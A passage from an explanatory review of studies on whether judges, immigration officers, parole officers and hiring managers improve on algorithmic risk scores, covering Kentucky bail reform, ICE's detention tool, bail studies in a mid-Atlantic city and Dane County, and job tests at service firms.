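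Albright used the second row of the table to estimate how often that happened. If the label had its full effect after the law, when every judge had to consider it, the earlier gap of 7.9 points suggests that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). The change of 6.2 points at the upper boundary is then the effect of the recommendation plus a fifth of the effect of the label. The label's effect there can be at most 8.1 points, because four-fifths of it cannot exceed the earlier gap of 6.5. A fifth of it is therefore between 0 and 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. This is the 30% to 40% increase.

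This range is less certain than it looks. The period before the law lasted less than three months, so the earlier gaps are imprecise, and the calculation treats the 80% as exact. If judges had used the category in only half of cases, the same formula would put the bottom of the range at about zero. This is pessimistic because it also assumes that the difference in felony records had no effect on judges.

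Another of Albright's tests, which depends less on the 80%, covers people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero, about 7% of cases. Judges would have known these people were low-risk without hearing the label, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation almost certainly had an effect of its own, though the size of that effect near the cutoff is harder to estimate.

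### Few extra releases, and a fading effect

According to The Intercept (2020), an earlier study of the same reform, published by Megan Stevenson in 2018, found that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, which is close to Albright's estimate. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, and Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

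The reform had a much smaller effect on the number of people in jail. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the share was lower than before the reform. Many of the defendants whom judges newly excused from paying bail could probably have paid it, so the reform saved them money without changing whether they were released. The new policy on citations may also have hidden part of the effect, since it kept some people with minor charges out of jail and left judges with a group facing more serious charges.

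Albright's data end in June 2013, so they miss much of the decline. Kentucky replaced the checklist with another tool the following month, which may explain some of the decline. But Virginia's judges also paid less attention to their score over time, so judges losing interest is a plausible explanation in both states.

Some judges released more than 70% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others released almost none. Stevenson and Doleac report that the median judge released 37% without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. This is compatible with the large effect Albright found, because raising a starting rate of 31% by half still leaves most defendants facing money bail.

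In slides on an earlier version of the research, Albright reported that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Individual judges may have treated the two groups differently, or Black defendants may have come more often before judges who disregarded the recommendation for everyone. These explanations call for different remedies, but the overall comparison does not distinguish between them.

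### Does a recommendation protect the judge from blame?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a visible mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release. Kentucky elects its judges. Stevenson and Doleac note the common belief that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who goes on to offend but may not notice when a judge detains someone needlessly.

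In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected loss from each choice. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of offending or missing court if released without money bail, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. A bad release loses the judge 100 units of reputation, and jailing someone loses 20. The expected loss is then 15 from release and 10 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation cuts the loss from a bad release to 60, the expected loss from release falls to 9 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's forecast has not changed.

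Albright tests the theory that a recommendation only passes on the forecast. If that were true, judges who already knew a defendant's category would have learned nothing new, and their decisions should not have changed. They did change, which is strong evidence against the theory. But the judges heard "moderate risk" without a probability, so some may still have taken the recommendation as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had assumed. This explanation is less convincing for people with no points and a misdemeanour charge, because few judges can have thought them dangerous.

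The recommendation may also have worked as a reminder. A judge making a quick decision over the phone may demand money out of habit, and hearing the recommendation, or having to give a reason for overriding it, could make the judge reconsider. The small change at the boundary between low and moderate risk suggests that judges did not respond much more strongly to the labels once they had to consider them, but it doesn't show whether the recommendation reminded them that release without money was an option. A reminder could also become less effective with repetition, which would fit the fading effect.

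It is harder to rule out that some judges followed the legislature's wishes for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants because they thought they should. That would produce the same pattern as judges seeking protection from blame, with more releases below the cutoff and no change above it. Albright cites a report that New York judges said they released people only "because the law forced them to". Those judges may have been deflecting blame or describing what they saw as their duty.

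Other evidence does show that judges think about their reputations. Esthappan, a researcher whose work is described in Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), found that this concern strongly influenced whether judges trusted risk scores. They often deferred to a score when they saw the charge as a product of poverty or addiction, because a mistake in such a case would do them little harm. Scores may therefore protect judges least in cases that alarm the public, where reliable protection would give them the most reason to defer to a score.

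One way to test whether judges followed the recommendation because it protected them from blame or because they took it as an instruction would be to see whether it had more effect when they had more to fear, such as shortly before an election. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to sentence more harshly at such times. Albright's paper does not make this comparison. Its evidence is consistent with protection from blame but does not show that this was the main reason. In another version of the abstract, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

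### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its recommendations in the opposite direction. Since 2013 its officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them. The tool adds up weighted points from databases and an interview, and rates each person's risk to public safety and risk of flight as low, medium or high. An officer agrees or disagrees with its recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

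On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after the change. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now issued many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse the releases that officers did order.

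Hausman finds that, before the change, ICE officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. A recommendation to release may offer little protection from blame to an officer whose superiors favour detention. ICE officers also lack a judge's independence and can be blamed for ignoring an instruction, so in their case blame and instruction are hard to tell apart.

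In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) found that overrides at ICE's New York office for people rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, before the tool changed. In February the homeland security secretary had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Officers were therefore already rejecting the tool's advice to release people, and the new version matched their decisions more closely. The override rate fell quickly in June, but this doesn't show that officers trusted the tool more, because it had stopped recommending release.

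Even so, the change to ICE's tool probably had an effect of its own, because releases fell by about half around a single date. If officers across the country had already stopped releasing people, removing the recommendation would have made little difference. Hausman cannot say how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation, because ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. Kentucky provides better evidence of a recommendation's effect because its scores stayed the same.

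Both sets of researchers have links to groups that have challenged ICE's detention practices. Hausman was a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until July 2019 and worked with the tool's data in lawsuits, as he states in the *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020). The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained the data that Koulish and Evans used. The main figures come from ICE's own records.

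The agency had also changed the scores to suit its policy in 2015, under the Obama administration, when it altered the tool so that people who had entered the country without authorisation after the start of 2014 could no longer be rated a low flight risk. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, conclude that the tool's recommendations followed enforcement policy instead of risk. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make it recommend what staff already preferred.

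## Do judges improve on bail recommendations? Two studies with different answers

Kentucky's reform showed that a recommendation can change bail decisions, but not whether judges were right to override it. Two later studies address that question. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in a large American city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that following the algorithm alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the officials' decisions did. Both algorithms are points-based checklists. These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because only the first study compares judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

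### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues studied an unnamed mid-Atlantic city that has given its bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The checklist produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrest leads to a recommendation to detain, which judges received in about 16% of cases. Everyone else gets a recommendation to release, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

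The judges paid some attention to this advice. The share of defendants they released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changes. But they released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 18% of the recommendations.

These judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. It contained the scores, the facts used to calculate them, and details the checklist doesn't use, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor. So the judges' private information came mostly from those other details in the report, and very little came from seeing or questioning the defendant.

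The law also gave the judges a narrow task. They were supposed to release most defendants while limiting missed hearings and new arrests, which the researchers together call misconduct. They could consider other facts only as signs of those risks. Mistakes are therefore easier to define here than in Virginia's sentencing courts.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override a recommendation because she wants to release more people than the cutoff allows, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second reason tests her forecasts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 85 with the lowest scores. If fewer of the judge's 85 than of the algorithm's 85 miss court or face a new arrest, she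 chose better than the algorithm.

Selective labels make it hard to compare judges with the algorithm. The judge detained some of the 85 people with the lowest scores, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant gives a range too wide to be useful, with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

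The researchers use the court's system for assigning cases to narrow this range. The court is open day and night and judges rotate through the shifts, so the time of arrest mostly determines which judge a defendant gets. Among defendants who arrive at similar times, assignment is close to random, and the researchers confirmed that defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ systematically between judges.

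They then take all the defendants with scores at or below some cutoff. For each judge, they calculate what share of this group the judge released and what share of those released went on to commit misconduct. This gives 62 points, one per judge. A line through the points, extended to a release rate of 100%, estimates the misconduct rate if every defendant in the group had been released. This is the missing number, since the algorithm would have released all of them. For the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, about 84.5% of the total, the estimated misconduct rate is 13.8%.

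Repeating this at other cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate. The last step is to subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate from the judge's actual rate and correct for luck, because a judge with few cases can look very good or very bad by chance.

The method depends on extending the line correctly, but in this city the line does not have to go far because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. As a check, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the few remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

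### Most overrides made things worse

In the main estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the checklist algorithm and 10% did better. The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same split. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also trained a model on the same facts, and it did slightly better than the checklist and better than 95% of judges.

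Most judges (69%) did worse than even a rule that released the same share of defendants at random. Such a rule ignores the score, unlike the random overriding in the first section's example, which starts from the recommendations. Random release would produce the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, which the researchers estimate at 14.7%. The actual rate among the people judges released was 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the other 17% would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, so the judges would have been detaining people who were safer than the ones they released.

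That may be true, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that judges did worse than the algorithm. The 14.7% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the misconduct rate of the detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The margin on the 69% of judges is about 28 points, compared with 12 points on the 90%.

Angelova and colleagues also point out that the city could lower the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everybody. By the figures above, total misconduct would still rise, from about 13 incidents per 100 people arrested to nearly 15.

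The researchers also estimated how differently each judge treated white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in this group.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others and had similar experience, politics and demographics. The only clear difference in background was that judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With only 62 judges and many traits tested, this link could easily be a coincidence. The difference in performance was probably not luck, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half.

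Both groups used the facts on the checklist in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone. If the judges had followed the predicted decisions, the two groups would have had almost the same misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, and the other judges' led to more, which suggests that private information helped the first group and misled the second.

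Some of this is visible in the written reports. The weaker judges were harder than the better ones on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release defendants despite a pretrial officer's recorded warning, which did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted more to other people's crimes. Angelova and colleagues looked at what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points, even though the case should have had almost no bearing on unrelated defendants. The better judges showed no detectable fall. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research,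 shows the weaker judges' rate reaching its lowest point, about 12 percentage points below normal, two shifts after the case. The release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. This fits their decisions in court, where the weaker judges required money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better ones for defendants with the same score. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

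These habits make it harder to attribute the difference between the groups to forecasting skill. The study counts a defendant who cannot pay bail as detained. When a judge sets a bail amount, who goes free therefore depends on defendants' savings, and a poor result may reflect those savings more than a poor forecast. If supervision or treatment gets people to court, the better judges' results are partly due to the help they ordered. Their outcomes were better, but a city that wanted to copy them might do more by changing release conditions than by training judges to predict.

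### Judges facing re-election

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested whether judges follow a recommendation more closely when they have more to fear from a mistake. They studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

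The closer agreement before elections is what one would expect if judges use the recommendation to avoid blame, because an opponent can easily attack a judge for releasing someone the algorithm marked for detention. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that judges become harsher before elections whatever the algorithm recommends. In either case, it was not a sign that judges had come to trust the score or were using it better.

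### A randomised trial in Dane County

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city always saw the score, so we cannot tell from their records how they would have decided without it. The trial in Dane County was designed to find out. It used the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist of nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent offence. It leaves out race and gender. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development, and more than 40 jurisdictions have used it, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*.

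In Dane County, a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. Judicial officers called commissioners make the decision, though the research papers call them judges. They have more information than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. A police officer's sworn account describes the incident, the defence lawyer may explain the person's work and family ties, and the prosecutor can add to the criminal history.

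In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the commissioner a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analysis covers 1,891 people from the first year, counting only each person's first arrest.

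Cash bail was almost equally common in both groups, but counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the score changed who had to pay.

| Recommendation | Given cash bail, score not shown | Given cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

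Commissioners who saw the recommendation followed it by being stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two shifts cancelled out, much as they did in Virginia. Their decisions matched the recommendation 76% of the time, compared with 70% when they didn't see it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing where the prosecution wanted $300 bail for a man with three pending cases. The official called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, releasing him on a signature bond. If scores mostly change decisions in close cases, we would expect an effect of about this size.

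Imai and colleagues also found hints that the score made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, although the checklist does not ask about gender. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so this is weak evidence and mainly a reason to look again with more data.

### Did the score reduce mistakes?

Imai and colleagues report enough counts to calculate the change in mistakes by the method described earlier. Without the score, commissioners gave signature bonds to 211 people who were later arrested again and 494 who were not, out of 943 cases. With the score, the numbers were 202 and 503, out of 948. Wrong releases fell by about 1.1 per 100 cases, and right releases rose by about 0.7 per 100. Since both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble, needless demands for cash bail must have fallen by the same 0.7. Altogether, commissioners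 with the score made just under two fewer mistakes per 100 cases.

Chance could easily produce a difference that small. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about seven mistakes per 100 either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, likewise found no significant improvement for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent offences. They call their estimates relatively precise, which is fair if the question is whether the score greatly improved decisions, but an improvement of two or three mistakes per 100 would have been too small to detect.

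The full trial had more than twice as many cases. Danser, Greiner and colleagues published its final results in a January 2024 summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The effect on decisions was again modest. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of that difference came from commissioners setting bail of $500 or less instead. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the score were arrested again, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed hearings, violent offences, days in jail and racial disparities did not detectably change either.

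Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the assessment did not predict well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would stay out of trouble under a stricter bail decision and get into it under a more lenient one. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If this is right, even a perfectly accurate score could have prevented very little trouble.

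A flaw in the design may also have hidden some of the score's influence. The same commissioners decided cases with and without the printout, so they could have learned which facts the checklist counts and applied that knowledge when they had no printout. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it, although slow learning over many months would be hard to detect. Before the question was settled, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant from January 2020.

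### The algorithm alone in Dane County

Nobody in the trial let the algorithm decide by itself, so researchers have to infer how it would have performed. When the commissioner and the algorithm agree, they make the same mistakes, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In the group without the score, commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the court saw how those people behaved. Commissioners also demanded cash from 89 people for whom the algorithm recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider every possibility for these unknown cases, which gives a range for the difference in performance between the algorithm and the commissioners.

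Even at the end of the range most favourable to the algorithm, it would have produced more false positives (needless cash bail) than the commissioners did. The algorithm and the commissioners did not differ clearly in how many risky people they would have released. This pattern is not surprising, because the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the commissioners demanded it in 25%.

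Whether the algorithm was worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is, which Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the reader to judge. The commissioners did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. For missed hearings, the threshold is 1.63. For new violent offences it is only 0.35, because these are so rare that most cash bail is needless if the aim is to prevent violence. Below each threshold, the data don't show which was better. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1.

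According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the algorithm leads to worse performance. That claim is too strong if the two errors are considered equally bad. In that case, the overall result for new arrests is inconclusive, although the algorithm did significantly worse for non-white defendants.

The researchers also gave the checklist's facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and asked it to decide each case. Its decisions also required cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioners' did. The test provides little evidence about how newer models would perform, or what a model could do with the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

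### Why the answers differ

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 in the analysis of mistakes |
| Officials | 62 judges, each compared with the algorithm | Commissioners, assessed as a group |
| Algorithm's release rate | Set equal to the judge's | Set by the county's own cutoff |
| Errors | Misconduct among those released | Wrong releases and needless cash bail |
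| Official's extra information | The rest of a written report | Police account and both lawyers |

The most important difference between the two studies is how they treat the release rate. Angelova and colleagues compare how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants when both release the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the recommendation as the county set it, with a cutoff stricter than the commissioners' own. An algorithm can rank people better than an official and still do worse because its cutoff is badly set. Imai and colleagues used a different approach and reached a similar view of the cutoff, concluding that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a new crime is considered very harmful. Comparing the two places properly would require moving Dane County's cutoff until the algorithm recommended cash bail in 25% of cases.

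The algorithm in Dane County might still not outperform the commissioners, because the tools seem to differ in quality. In the mid-Atlantic city, released people whom the algorithm had recommended detaining were about 15 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those it had recommended releasing. Dane County's scores separated people much less well, so commissioners there lost less by ignoring them. Hearings with lawyers on both sides also gave the commissioners better information beyond what the algorithm used.

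The other differences limit what the Dane County trial could have found. An average for the whole group would not reveal a skilled minority like the 10% in the mid-Atlantic city, and the first-year sample was too small to detect an effect the size of the 2.4 points that Angelova and colleagues measured there. The Dane County trial also puts a strict algorithm at a disadvantage because it counts needless cash bail as an error, even if the person pays at once and goes home. In the mid-Atlantic city, that person counts as released.

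Some of the two studies' findings are compatible. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who saw a score did worse than the score alone would have. In Dane County, judges who saw a score did no better than judges who never saw it. Both results would occur if judges overrode the score in the wrong cases.

### What missed hearings and new arrests leave out

A judge might object that these studies measure the wrong thing. Detaining a parent with a new job does more harm than detaining someone with no children and no job, and one murder is worse than a hundred missed hearings. A judge who weighs these differences will release some people with high scores and detain some with low ones, and will look inaccurate in a study that counts every incident equally.

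Angelova and colleagues reply first that the law in the city they studied forbids judges to pursue other aims, so judges who do are failing at their legal task even if they forecast well. The researchers accept that in this case they could not attribute the whole gap to bad predictions. They also repeated the analysis with missed hearings alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, and then with each incident weighted by its estimated cost to society. The results were similar, and with the cost weights 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In separate analyses of groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

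This answers the suspicion that judges were simply accepting more missed hearings in return for fewer violent crimes. It is less convincing about the rarest and worst crimes, because the researchers deliberately used the lowest available cost in each category. They counted every offence against a person as an assault, even murder, so a judge who detains people mainly to prevent murders would get no extra credit for doing so. The subgroup results also cannot show whether judges were merciful to individuals for reasons that no database records.

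Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with part of the objection by not assuming how much worse one kind of error is than the other. But they acknowledge a limitation that may matter more, which is that they count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed misconduct on a signature bond, whether or not bail prevented it. Imai and colleagues had separated "preventable" cases, in which a stricter decision stops the misconduct, from "risky" ones, in which the misconduct happens anyway. Telling them apart requires stronger assumptions, including that the researchers have all the relevant information the judge had, and they did not have it in Dane County.

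If Danser and colleagues are right that only about 5% of defendants are preventable cases, most of the "correct" cash bail in Dane County achieved nothing. MDRC's findings from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, offer some support for this. The county released more people after adopting the Public Safety Assessment and related reforms, without an increase in missed hearings or new charges. An official or algorithm could therefore score well on accuracy by demanding money from people whose behaviour it would not change.

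### Overrides in parole supervision

A study of parole in Georgia, *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), seems to give a more favourable picture of human judgment. It used records of people who left prison between 2013 and 2015. A risk score from 1 to 10 led to a recommendation for standard, high or specialised supervision, and parole officers could override it. Among 8,352 people with scores near a cutoff, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 and lighter supervision for 941.

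Within three years, 55% of people supervised more strictly than recommended were arrested again, compared with 62% of those supervised as recommended and 63% of those supervised less strictly. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that strict overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones saved resources without clearly increasing it.

The causal claim depends on the random assignment of parolees to officers. But officers did not choose at random whom to override, so the raw figures reflect that choice. The parolees they supervised more strictly had more prior arrests for violence but fewer prior felony arrests overall, and might have had fewer new arrests even without the stricter supervision.

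Even if stricter supervision did reduce reoffending, this would not show that the officers' choices were better than the score's, because extra supervision might have helped anyone who received it. A fair test would follow the logic of the bail study and hold the amount of supervision fixed, comparing the 1,254 people the officers chose with the 1,254 ranked next by the score. Powell worked for the Georgia agency that employs the officers and supplied the data, and the agency could put the answer to practical use.

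## Job tests in 15 service firms: managers who hired against the score

Like many bail judges, hiring managers often see a score but can decide against it. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that began giving managers a test score for each applicant. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed in the job about a quarter longer. But the managers who most often chose lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones had hires who left sooner.

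### The test and the managers

The firms were all filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, which Hoffman and colleagues could not name but compare to data entry, call-centre work and marking standardised tests. Each person worked alone on one main task. Turnover was expensive because firms paid for several weeks of training, and the median worker left after 99 days.

A company that sells job tests supplied the test and the data, which cover hires from roughly 2007 to 2013. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes online answering questions about their skills, personality and likely reactions to problems at work. The company built its formula by comparing earlier workers' answers with how long they stayed and how well they performed, and updated it as new data came in. The formula is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was closer to a checklist or to a complicated learned model.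 It rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red.

The managers were recruiters, who generally did not supervise the people they hired. They had résumés and interviews as well as the test's colour rating. The firms encouraged them to use the test, and some had policies against hiring low scorers, but managers had wide discretion to overrule it. In the average applicant pool, they hired 23% of green applicants, 18% of yellow and 8% of red.

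### What the test did for job tenure

The firms introduced the test at different locations in different months, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare the change in tenure at locations that had just adopted it with the change at locations that had not. They had records of about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after testing began.

The test increased tenure by just over 25% when the researchers compared people hired in the same month and allowed for those still employed. The share of hires who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. In the raw data, completed stays averaged 252 days before testing and 116 days after it, mainly because people hired earlier had more time to build up long stays. The estimate from completed stays alone is smaller, at about 14%. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, gives 15%.

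These estimates would be too high if firms had introduced the test first where retention was about to improve. The adoption date had no clear relationship with how long a location's workers had stayed before the test or whether that was changing. Staff at the testing company gave practical reasons for the timing, such as whether managers had time to oversee the change. However, all the firms had chosen to buy a test, and firms that had not might gain less from one.

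### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one goes unhired. A manager with no green applicants cannot pass one over, so to compare managers, the researchers needed a rate that accounted for the applicants each had to choose from.

The researchers grouped applicants into pools, each made up of the people one manager was considering at one location in one month. Hiring a yellow applicant counts as one exception for each green applicant left unhired, and hiring a red applicant counts as one for each green or yellow applicant left unhired. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the maximum possible in that pool.

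Suppose a manager has three jobs to fill and ten applicants, of whom five are green, three are yellow and two are red. The worst choice is to hire both reds and a yellow, which produces 19 exceptions.

| Hired | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 green | 0 | 0% |
| 2 green, 1 yellow | 1 × 3 = 3 | 16% |
| 1 green, 1 yellow, 1 red | 1 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 10 | 53% |
| 1 yellow, 2 red | 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | 100% |

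Picking three of the ten at random would give an average exception rate of 38%. The actual average across the firms' pools was 22%, and 86% of hires came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would produce. So most managers followed the test to some extent, but their exception rates varied considerably, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

Oddly, the formula counts hiring one yellow ahead of 20 greens as 20 exceptions, but hiring one ahead of a single green as one. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a simpler measure, which gave two points for each green hire and one for each yellow.

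### What the exceptions should reveal

Nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so researchers usually cannot tell whether a manager was right to make a particular exception to the score. Hoffman and colleagues instead studied what kind of manager makes many exceptions.

In the paper's model, a manager values an applicant at (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the applicant's worth to the firm and b is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. The weight k measures how much these other things count. The manager also has private information about a from the interview and résumé, and the quality of that information may be good or poor.

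If k is zero, a manager goes against the colours only when private information about an applicant is strong enough to outweigh them. Managers with better information then make more exceptions, and their hires stay longer. A high k also leads to more exceptions, but for reasons unrelated to the applicant's worth, and the hires are worse. One manager might take a yellow applicant who kept a similar job for four years, and another might take one who supports the manager's football team. Both count as exceptions, but the first hire should stay longer.

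Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days less for the median worker. This estimate compares managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. It is imprecise, and the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11%.

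The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions. It increased tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. This difference is larger but harder to interpret, because the managers at locations with more exceptions might already have been good judges of applicants, leaving the test less room to improve hiring.

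Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers' exceptions were well judged by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. If managers were right to choose a yellow applicant over a green one, the yellow should have stayed longer in the job. The greens stayed about 4% longer, a difference that chance could explain. The results were clearer when managers had hired a red applicant first. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer.

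This is fairly strong evidence against hiring reds but weak evidence against hiring yellows. Even the stronger comparison may make the test look better than it is, because managers eventually hired these passed-over applicants, who may have been better than those who were never hired.

In the model, b covers both prejudice and honest error, so a manager who reads too much into a good interview counts as biased in the same way as one who dislikes a certain group. The data did not include race, sex or age, so the researchers could not test for discrimination directly.

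### Rejected offers and unlucky pools

The data show who was hired but not who received an offer, which is their most serious gap. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the formula counts exceptions that the manager never chose to make. Refusals may be most common where the job compares badly with others nearby, and workers there would also tend to leave sooner. More exceptions would then go with shorter stays, as they would if managers had used bad judgment.

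Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment and for trends at each location. They also repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which covered 84% of hires, and the result held. In these pools, a manager is less likely to run out of green applicants willing to take the job, though it can still happen.

A manager might also make exceptions because the green applicants in a particular month are unusually weak. The average manager hired from 18 pools, so such bad luck should even out over time, unless some managers at a location always got the worse applicants. Many court studies can rule that out because cases go to judges more or less at random, but applicants in the hiring study may not have reached recruiters that way.

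### Is a long stay a good hire?

Managers may have been looking for something other than how long a worker would stay. A fast worker who leaves after three months could be worth more than a slow one who stays for six.

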